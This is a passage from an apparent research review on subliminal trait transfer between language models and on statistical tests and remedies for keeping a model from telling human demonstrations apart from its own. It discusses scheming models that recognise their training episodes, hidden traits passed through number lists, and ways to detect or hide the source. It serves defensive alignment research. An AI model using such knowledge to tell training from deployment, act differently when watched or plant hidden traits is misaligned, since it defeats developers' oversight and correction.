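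The method first uses gradient descent to learn a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of words at the model's input. It then asks the model to put the soft prompt into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. For number lists written by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini, which was given examples from the data and the scores of its earlier guesses, named the animal in none of its 20 runs. Gradients alone were not enough, since six other methods that used them also scored zero, and several returned gibberish.

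Researchers can also look for the signal in the trained weights, but training changes a model for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which students never saw text by the model with the trait, which acted as a judge and only scored their lists of invented words or numbers. The researchers trained students in pairs whose judges preferred different animals. Both students in a pair usually moved the same way, and the standard deviation of this shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the trait signal. Only the difference between the two students revealed the judge's influence.

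Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, isolate the trait by comparing several datasets from one teacher. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and record the changes in its weights. Averaging the changes cancels what is specific to one task, but leaves the trait mixed with skills that several tasks share, and the skills usually account for more of the change. To separate them, the method assumes that the trait varies less across datasets than the skills do, and divides each component's average by its variance. If the trait component averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill component averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the results are 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill.

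With datasets from seven new tasks, the method recovered the teachers' animal preferences without labels. Removing the recovered direction from the weights suppressed the preference and barely affected task performance. The calculation always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues recommend exaggerating the direction and watching how the model's behaviour changes.

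### Disputes about the mechanism

Researchers disagree about how a list of numbers can transmit a preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that most of the effect comes from one steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The owl prompt acts on the teacher roughly like such a vector. It makes the teacher talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses, because of quirks in that model's weights. The filter removes mentions of owls but not the changes in the digits. A student that starts with the same weights can best reproduce those digits by acquiring the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls.

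Several experiments support this account. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists left the student with almost none of the trait. Using the vector in place of the owl prompt still passed the trait on. The account also predicts which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals, the strength of the preference that the vector produced directly had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the preference that students acquired. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the original Qwen model, and its students acquired no preference either. The vector doesn't explain the whole effect, since removing it from a trained student eliminated only a little over half of the trait.

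Blank and colleagues found that adding up gradients isn't always enough to transmit a trait. The trait appeared with Adam, a common training method that scales the step for each parameter separately. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without transmitting the trait, because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Blank and colleagues mention another group that got plain gradient descent to work after tuning, but could not reproduce that result.

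Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the digits have any meaningful connection with the animal. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should weaken meaningful connections and strengthen accidental ones. The student's change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This supports the view that quirks of the weights carry much of the signal.

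Their other results are harder to reconcile with the steering-vector account. Students acquired the steering vector when it had been used to control their teacher, but not when the teacher had a system prompt instead, even though the prompted teachers' students acquired the preference at least as well. The two groups' results may conflict partly because they measured different things. Blank and colleagues took their vector from the effect of the system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from the model's responses to questions about animals. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a steering vector directly from the prompted teachers' data, and this failed too.

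Another dispute concerns LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition determines how many parameters it has. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that traits transfer best at intermediate ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and no rank worked for dolphins. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in any of three models.

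Nief and colleagues showed that the effect also depends heavily on context. They trained Qwen students, with one of three system prompts, on number lists from a teacher that had a preference for wolves. The table shows the share of answers that named wolves at the rank where that share was highest. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested with "You are Qwen…" | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT…" |
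|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

The student trained as ChatGPT almost always named wolves when tested as ChatGPT and almost never when tested as Qwen. This matters for Greenblatt's argument because a developer who tested this student only with its training prompt would be badly misled about its behaviour under other prompts.

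The effect is probably more than a LoRA artefact. Hu and colleagues strengthened it by training only the student's embedding matrix, which converts tokens into numbers. It then appeared even in models that had shown none under standard LoRA training. Their method could also recover the trait from data that had failed to change the student. With Llama 3.1 8B, Nief and colleagues found no effect, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for good training settings, and their students then named the target animal almost 100% of the time. A corpus can therefore carry a signal even when a student trained on it doesn't change.

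Results also conflict on whether the signal is specific to one model. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo's steering vectors made a Qwen teacher's number lists harder to predict. But Amram found that Qwen's base model could partly read hidden instructions in Olmo's output, and that Olmo's base model could partly read those in Qwen's. The clearest case was the secret wish to harm, where Qwen's base model did nearly as well as Olmo's own. The output in that case was written advice, whose wording may carry meaning that any language model can pick up, whereas the digits in a list may depend more on one model's quirks. Draganov and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects, as they do in most demonstration corpora.

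### Acquiring a trait and knowing the author

The signal can be concentrated in a small part of an episode. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared each token's probability under prompts with and without a trait. In 7,288 sequences by a teacher that preferred owls, the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for an average of 67% of its total difference. An observer who had both sets of probabilities could find these tokens, but a reader with only the text would see ordinary numbers.

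The student can acquire a blurred version of the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one trait changed the probabilities of 30 related answers. A teacher told that its favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of 900 cases, well above the 3% expected by chance but too unreliable to identify a teacher with confidence.

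These experiments show that a corpus can leave a trace in a model even when no single example displays it, but they don't show that the student represents where the corpus came from. Training only rewards the student for predicting the next number, and a preference for owls can help with that whether or not the student represents that a model with that preference wrote the lists.

Human demonstrators share no parameters with the student, so they cannot transmit traits through quirks of its weights, but consistent human habits can still add up in the gradients. Model-written demonstrations can influence the student in both ways, especially when they come from older checkpoints of the same model, as they often did for Beam. Replacing human episodes with model episodes could therefore change the student's behaviour even if each model episode passed as human when tested individually.

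### Facts inferred from scattered documents

Models can sometimes state a fact that they could only have worked out by combining many training examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five real cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". There were 5,045 examples for each labelled city, using only known cities at least 2,000 km away from it. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

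Another of their tasks closely resembles detecting a stock phrase. The models trained on single flips of a coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked about the coin, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to "0.8". The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

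On all five tasks, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked better than putting up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt, which worked barely better than using 10. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing. In early trials, GPT-4 learned better than GPT-3.5 from examples in its prompt. Longer contexts and written reasoning may have since narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning further.

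Labels like "City 50337" let a model group related training examples, but a mixed corpus of demonstrations may have no such labels. One task by Treutlein and colleagues comes closer to this. Each training document contained three pairs of numbers produced by one of two functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", without naming the function. The models learned to predict the numbers almost perfectly. They did poorly, but better than the baseline, at choosing the correct set of functions from several options, and they had some success in saying how many functions there were. So a model can learn to predict data from a mixture of two sources very well while being barely able to describe the mixture.

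*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reviews related work in which models fine-tuned to take the risky option described themselves as risky. Those models could report a habit they had learned, which is different from identifying who wrote the training examples.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to testing authorship. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no sample replies. They then showed each model a conversation with replies in one chatbot's manner, as if the model had written them, and asked for its name.

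GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from its replies, but both models had trouble with the other chatbots. GPT-4o was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing its replies than before. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Pangolin's habit of replying in German is also far more obvious than most differences between human and model writing. The result suggests that a model can connect an author's work with a description of the author that it saw in training, at least when the clue is very strong.

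### Learning which sources to trust

A model can also treat sources differently without being able to state which is which. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset built from facts about 4,000 famous people. Its questions refer to these people by random aliases, and separate statements link the aliases to names, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement begins with one of two random strings, or tags, which stand for two sources. Only the statements with the first tag agree with the answers to the questions.

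After training on this data, the model received true statements about new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other, without any accompanying questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. When the tags were right only 95% of the time in the first stage, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement agreed with the answers it had trained on.

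The researchers suggest that gradients explain part of this. After the first stage, a statement's gradient was closer in direction to the gradients of the matching questions when the statement had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one, so learning a statement with the reliable tag also improved the answers. The effect weakened as the model processed more examples per step and effectively disappeared when each step used the whole dataset, though overall performance declined too.

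One result complicates the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, statements with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, but on that test, at least, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one.

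The model's activations also seem not to hold an accessible record of the source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activations while the model answered a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The probe failed in their standard setup, where the tag came first in each statement, but succeeded when the alias came first. A model can therefore learn more from one source than from another even when a simple probe can't recover the source.

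Later work on trust in sources mostly names the source in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives models fictional informants and a record of each one's accuracy. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) examines what vision-language models have learned about the credibility of eight news outlets. Both study how a model uses a source it can identify, whereas a model training on unlabelled demonstrations would have to infer the source from the text.

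None of these experiments trains a model on an unlabelled mixture of human and model episodes and then tests what it has learned about their source. Researchers could adapt the design of Krasheninnikov and colleagues by replacing the tags with human and model writing and making only one of the two reliable. If the model learned more from new statements in the reliable style, its updates would depend on something related to the source. Such a result is plausible because models already respond differently to text they produced themselves. The researchers would also need to ask the model who wrote each statement, because a difference in learning wouldn't show that it could name the author. Its accuracy on a statement seen alone still could not exceed the single-episode limit.

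## Measuring and reducing differences between corpora

To check whether human and model demonstrations differ, a developer can train a classifier to separate them and test it on episodes left out of training. Repeating the check after trying to reduce the differences shows whether the attempt worked.

### A test for single episodes and for groups

A two-sample test assesses whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a version that uses a classifier. The tester labels one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, accuracy on n test episodes varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 1,000 test episodes that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% would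 be significant at the 5% level.

Demonstrations need a longer procedure, because people's episodes depend on one another:

1. Choose the observer. For Greenblatt's argument this is the model itself, fine-tuned to name the source.
2. Choose the unit, which is the largest set of episodes that the observer could know to share a source, such as one batch or one context.
3. Hold out whole demonstrators and whole topics for the test.
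4. Train the classifier on single episodes and measure its accuracy on the held-out ones.
5. Train it again on groups of k episodes that share a source, with k rising from 2 to the size of the unit. The classifier should read each group as a whole.
6. Calculate p-values by shuffling the source labels of whole demonstrators or batches.
7. Report accuracy for each k, next to the same figures for two teams of human annotators.

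The third step matters because a classifier could score well by learning the habits of the busiest annotators without learning anything about people in general. Rivera Soto and colleagues used different authors for training and evaluation, and matched the lengths of human and model texts. However, a model in training has already been trained on its own annotators' work. A second test, with the same annotators in the classifier's training and evaluation data, would show how well the model could use that information.

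Testing a classifier on topics held out of its training need not lower its accuracy much. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the same prompts and trained classifiers to name the model behind each response. Accuracy was 97.1% with five chat models, compared with 20% for guessing. With four smaller models, classifiers trained on responses to one set of prompts were between 88% and 99% accurate on responses to another set.

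The fifth step is there to catch dependence. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for a test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the significance level is α, power is about

Φ((ε√n − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/√(¼ − ε²)).

The table applies it to the stock phrase (found in 50% of human episodes and 55% of the model's) and to the annotators' bullet-point habits. It shows how much test data is needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, assuming the best possible classifier.

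| Difference | Group size k | Accuracy | Groups needed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 1 | 52.5% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Stock phrase | 100 | 69% | 40 | 4,000 |
| Bullet-point habits | 1 | 50% | No number is enough | – |
| Bullet-point habits | 2 | 66% | 58 | 116 |

Grouping wastes data when episodes are independent, because a single verdict on a group of 100 doesn't record how strong the evidence was. But grouping is essential in the bullet-point case. Averaging a single-episode classifier's scores, as Rivera Soto and colleagues did, would not help there, because the individual scores contain no evidence of the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggested a related classifier for future work, which would read two examples and predict whether they come from the same sample.

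Shuffling the labels of single episodes would give false alarms. Suppose two teams of 20 annotators come from the population in the bullet-point example, and each person writes 50 answers. A test that treats all 2,000 answers as independent would find a significant difference in bullet points about 73% of the time, although both teams are human. Shuffling whole annotators between the teams avoids this problem but requires enough annotators. With three on each team, the labels can be assigned in only 20 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

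### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a two-sample test that does not require training a classifier. The tester chooses a kernel k(x, y), which is a function that scores how similar two episodes are, and compares similarity within each source to similarity between them:

MMD = E[k(h, h′)] + E[k(m, m′)] − 2E[k(h, m)].

Here h and h′ are two independent human episodes, m and m′ are two independent model episodes, and E is the average. Some papers call this quantity the squared MMD. One possible kernel equals 1 if both episodes contain the stock phrase or both lack it, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5 for two human episodes, 0.505 for two model episodes, and 0.5 for one of each, so the MMD is 0.005. For the bullet points, the MMD on single answers is exactly zero. If the unit is instead a pair of answers by one author, and the kernel equals 1 when two pairs show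 the same pattern, the MMD rises to 0.102.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to a language model are running the model they advertise. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It also detected, more than half the time, a model fine-tuned for a single pass on 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

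The choice of kernel determines what the test can detect. A kernel that counts only exact duplicates will detect any difference given enough samples, much like a count of repeated plots, but a small sample of long answers may contain no duplicates. Neither MMD nor the classifier test is always better. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, their classifier test detected the difference in every trial, and the most thorough version of MMD detected it in 91% of trials. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, both detected the difference almost every time.

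More recently, *AgentProv* (2026) applied MMD to actions by comparing the tools that AI agents choose. Its kernel equals 1 when two choices are the same option from the same task template. Given enough samples, the method detects any difference in how often agents choose each tool. Because it compares choices one at a time, it would miss a difference in how an agent's choices depend on one another.

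Gao and colleagues' kernel compares only answers to the same prompt, which is a problem because most demonstration corpora have only one human answer per prompt. A rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, needs only one. The tester draws answers from a reference model, typically 100, and uses that model's probabilities to rank the answer under test among them. If the answer comes from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. A developer has its own model's probabilities, so it could rank each human demonstration among the model's answers in this way.

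### What a null result covers

When a classifier can't tell two corpora apart better than chance, the result applies only to similar classifiers. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four base models apart, and one built on BERT was right 66.0% of the time, while one built on a newer model, LLM2vec, was right 87.3% of the time. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 combinations of generation settings and found that changing one setting, a penalty on repeated words, could take detectors from near-perfect scores to complete failure.

 

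A test can also be too weak to detect the difference in question. Gao and colleagues' test struggled to detect the mildest form of compression they tried. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same test to compressed versions of smaller models and measured a power below 0.2, often close to the 0.05 expected from false alarms alone. A developer can check for this by planting a difference of known size, such as a phrase added to 2% of the model's episodes, and reporting whether the test detects it.

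Batches can differ greatly even when a test on single episodes gives a convincing null result. If a classifier is right on exactly half of 10,000 test episodes, its true accuracy could still be as high as 50.8%. A classifier would reach that accuracy if the model used some phrase in 1.6% of its episodes and people never used it. That phrase would appear in 80% of the model's batches of 100 episodes.

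Marcussen and colleagues' bounds don't close this gap, because they depend on what every observer up to a given size can do, and an experiment tests only a few of those observers.

### A budget for matching

The Hellinger bound gave a matching target for one supplier's delivery, and it gives one for a batch of any size. To keep the total variation distance of n independent episodes below 0.1, so that even an ideal observer is right at most 55% of the time, it is enough that

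d_H² ≤ 0.1²/(2n).

For 10,000 episodes, the limit on d_H² is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the sources differ only in how often they use a phrase that occurs about half the time, d_H² is about half the square of the difference in rates, so the two rates must match to within 0.1 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes needed from each source to measure the difference with a standard error of half the permitted amount.

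| Episodes the observer can connect | Largest d_H² | Largest difference in the phrase | Episodes needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 10 points | 200 |
| 20 | 0.00025 | 2.2 points | 4,000 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 1 point | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.1 points | 2,000,000 |

Checking the match therefore takes about 200 times as many episodes as the batch contains, which is impractical for a batch of 10,000 but manageable for a batch of 20.

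Rarer features have tighter limits. For a batch of 10,000 episodes, if people use a phrase in 5% of episodes, the model's rate must be within 0.04 percentage points of theirs. A phrase that people never use may appear in only one model episode in a million, though this bound is stricter than necessary and one in 100,000 would be low enough. The features also share a single overall limit. If 1,000 independent phrases each occurred about half the time and differed equally, each phrase's rate would have to match to within 0.003 percentage points.

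The budget assumes that episodes are independent. In the bullet-point example the rates match perfectly, but an observer can still identify the source from a few answers by one person. A developer has to reduce both the differences between single episodes and the dependence between episodes, but most remedies address only one.

| Remedy | Acts on | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks to sources at random | Single episodes and corpus | Clues in the prompt | Clues in the answer |
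| Shuffling sources within batches | Corpus | The knowledge that episodes share a source | Evidence in each episode |
| Many demonstrators, few episodes each | Corpus | Most dependence from personal habits | Average differences, drift |
| Varying the model's style | Mainly the corpus | Excessive uniformity | Habits common to all the styles |
| One rewriter for both sources | Single episodes and corpus | Differences in wording | Content, structure, some personal traits |
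| People continuing model text in short chunks | Single episodes | The link between model-written text and the end of training | Clues within a chunk |

### Remedies that act on the corpus

Random assignment makes the prompt useless as evidence of who produced a demonstration. The developer draws up one list of tasks and flips a coin for each to decide whether a person or the model does it. Chance may still give one source more coding tasks, but an observer who doesn't know the results of the coin flips can't tell which source that was. For a test, the developer can have the model answer every prompt that people answered. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses this design to check a classifier's predictions. It keeps each input, draws a new label from the predicted probabilities, and trains a second classifier to separate real labels from drawn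 ones.

Random assignment loses some of its benefit when annotators skip tasks. The developer could let them accept or refuse each task before the coin flip, so that both sources receive only accepted tasks. The corpus would then lack the tasks that people refuse, which conflicts with the assumption in Greenblatt's argument that training tasks look like the tasks met in use. Random assignment also doesn't remove differences between the answers. Sun and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, and their classifier still identified which model wrote each answer with 97.1% accuracy.

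Shuffling the sources within each batch stops an observer from combining evidence across episodes, because the observer no longer knows which episodes share a source. With the stock phrase, accuracy falls back to 52.5% for each episode. The order has to be random. If human and model episodes alternated, an observer who knew the pattern would only have to work out which source came first, and could use every episode to do so. With 1,000 episodes, accuracy would return to 94%. Shuffling takes little effort, but it makes quality control harder, so the developer should keep a private record of each episode's source.

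Spreading the work over more people reduces the dependence among answers caused by personal habits. In the bullet-point example, cutting each annotator's share from 50 answers to 5 lowers the overdispersion factor from 32.4 to 3.6. But collecting 1,000 answers at 5 per person requires 200 annotators instead of 20. If each needs two hours of training, total training time rises from 40 hours to 400, and few annotators will write enough to improve. Recruiting them all at once would also help limit drift.

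### Varying the model's style

A developer can instead make the model less uniform by giving it personas or fine-tuning separate copies on different annotators. This can imitate the dependence in human batches, but it helps little with single episodes if every persona shares the model's underlying habits. When Rivera Soto and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to rewrite AI comments in the style of particular people, StyleDetect still scored 0.98, the same as for unaltered text. The rewriting model they trained evaded detection much better, and improved when given more examples of each author's writing. It took 5.6 seconds per text, about ten times as long as generating one directly, and each of its three rounds of rewriting moved the text slightly further from its original meaning.

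Changing the sampling settings is easier but achieves less. Sun and colleagues generated text from one model with four common sampling methods, and a classifier could tell any two of them apart at most 59.6% of the time, so the settings evidently left most of the model's style unchanged. Changing them may therefore help text evade a particular detector without making it much more like human writing.

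Fine-tuning on shared data had a much larger effect. Responses from two base models could be told apart with 96.5% accuracy after their developers' own training, and with 59.8% after Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

Imitation training on people's answers should narrow the gap between human and model text in a similar way, though people vary more than ChatGPT does. Any small remaining difference would still be easier to detect across many responses. If the scores follow bell curves, an accuracy of 59.8% on one response would rise to about 87% on 20 responses from the same model.

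Differences between datasets also carry over into the text generated by models trained on them. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier that could tell three large collections of web text apart with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Such classifiers, trained only on the original texts, could also identify which collection a language model had trained on from the text it generated.

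### One rewriter for both sources

A commenter on *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* proposed passing both human and model text through a separate model that rewrites them. This rewriter would be rewarded for preserving the meaning and for making rewritten human text hard to distinguish from rewritten model text, much as a GAN trains its generator against a discriminator. The rewriting would tend to remove any quirk of human writing that the model can recognise but not reproduce.

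Passing human and model demonstrations through the same randomized rewriter cannot increase the total variation or Hellinger distance between them, because the rewriter adds no information about the source. Both corpora have to go through it, since rewriting only the model text would leave the rewriter's marks on that text alone. A rewriter that ignored its input would reduce the distance to zero but make the demonstrations worthless, so the practical question is how much of the difference a rewriter can remove while keeping the meaning.

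Ordinary paraphrasing removes little of the difference between models' responses. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses of all five chat models and trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions. Accuracy on the original responses was 97.8% in this comparison.

| Rewriting | Accuracy (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
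| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Only the summaries made a large difference, and they also discarded much of the content. These experiments compared models with one another. The rewriter wasn't trained to hide the source, so one trained to do that could do better.

Repeated paraphrasing may reduce the differences between human and model text. *PADBen* (2025) had a language model paraphrase human and model sentences in ten successive rounds. In a numerical representation of the text, the average positions of the two groups moved towards overlapping regions in the later rounds. This is weak evidence that paraphrasing hid the source, because averages can overlap while individual texts remain easy to tell apart.

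Text rewritten by a language model also keeps some signs of the writer's personal traits. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict facts about writers from their original texts, then tested them on versions polished by language models. The F1 score for gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623, still well above the 0.495 expected by chance. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the chance level of 0.244. Classifiers trained on the polished texts might have recovered more. Using the same rewriter for all annotators would therefore weaken the links between one annotator's episodes without removing them.

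The main drawback is that people no longer control the final wording of the training text. A rewriting model that developers have reason to distrust could change the demonstrations in ways that no reader would notice, so a weaker, trusted model would be safer. The difference between sources can also return when the trained model is in use, because its imitation of rewritten human text will again be imperfect. To address this, the commenter proposed periodically replacing the model's text with a rewritten version as it works. The model would then often read words it had not chosen, so surprising words would no longer show that a person wrote them.

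### People continuing the model's text

Roger's post proposes a different remedy, which accepts that a model may recognise its own writing. In the theoretical version, people supply the first word of each answer and a model learns to imitate it. For a new set of tasks that model supplies the first word, people continue from there, and a second model learns the second word. Each model then sees the same kind of opening in training as in use. Ten-word answers would need ten models, so the post also gives a practical version:

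1. People answer 0.5% of the tasks in full, and the model trains on their answers.
2. The model answers a new task, and the developer cuts its answer into chunks of k words.
3. For each possible cut, including the very beginning, a person reads the text so far and writes the next k words.
4. The model trains on these human chunks, and the cycle repeats until 1% of the tasks have been used.
5. The model does the remaining 99%.

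After this training, an opening in the model's style no longer shows that training is over. The only clue left is the current chunk, so k must be small enough that the model can't tell within k words who is writing. The post suggests finding k by training models to distinguish the two sources, which should measure their ability fairly because the developer knows every correct answer. People could also write more like the model, provided they are confident that the differences they remove are harmless.

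In 2024 the post conjectured that chunks of about 200 words would be short enough for larger versions of the language models of the time and would cost less than ten times as much as full human answers. It reports no experiment for either figure. The cost depends on the length of the answer. If a person has to solve the rest of the task at the start of each chunk and keeps only the first 200 words each time, an answer of m chunks takes (m + 1)/2 times as much writing as a single full answer, which is three times as much for 1,000 words and ten times as much for 3,800.

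The person also has to take over work that someone else began. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that this kind of training assumes an expert can judge each situation locally and correctly, which is often untrue in long tasks that use tools. For example, someone who joins a failed search for a bug after 29 steps has to find out what those steps established.

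### Evidence from DAgger

Chunked continuation closely resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation learning algorithm from 2011. In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert says what to do in each situation that arises, and the expert's answers are added to the training data. In the worst case, the errors of plain imitation grow with the square of the task's length, while DAgger's grow in proportion to it.

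Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to software agents, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert. The expert and a smaller student took turns at random. The student acted more often as training went on, but always trained on what the expert would have done. The table gives the share of tasks solved on a standard test of fixing real software bugs.

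| Student | Before training | Imitating complete expert episodes | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler mixture in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The student begins each task, and the expert takes over at a random step and finishes it. Students trained only on the expert's part solved 13% to 14% more tasks, in relative terms, than students that imitated complete expert episodes. This mixture is less suitable than short chunks for hiding the source, because the expert does everything after the switch, and a long stretch of expert work would show the student that it was in training.

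Both studies used models as experts and measured task success. Neither tested whether the student could recognise its training episodes, so they are stronger evidence that the method trains capable agents than that it defends against scheming.

Li and colleagues let the 4B student work alone and measured how far its probabilities differed from the expert's, using the average log-likelihood ratio per token. With plain imitation, this fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. At 0.10 per token, assuming natural logarithms, the evidence that the student wrote the text reaches average odds of about 20 to 1 after 30 tokens, or about 22 words. An observer would need both models' probabilities to use all of this evidence. A larger model imitating people might match them much more closely than this small student matched the expert,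 but unless it does, the 200-word figure is far too long.
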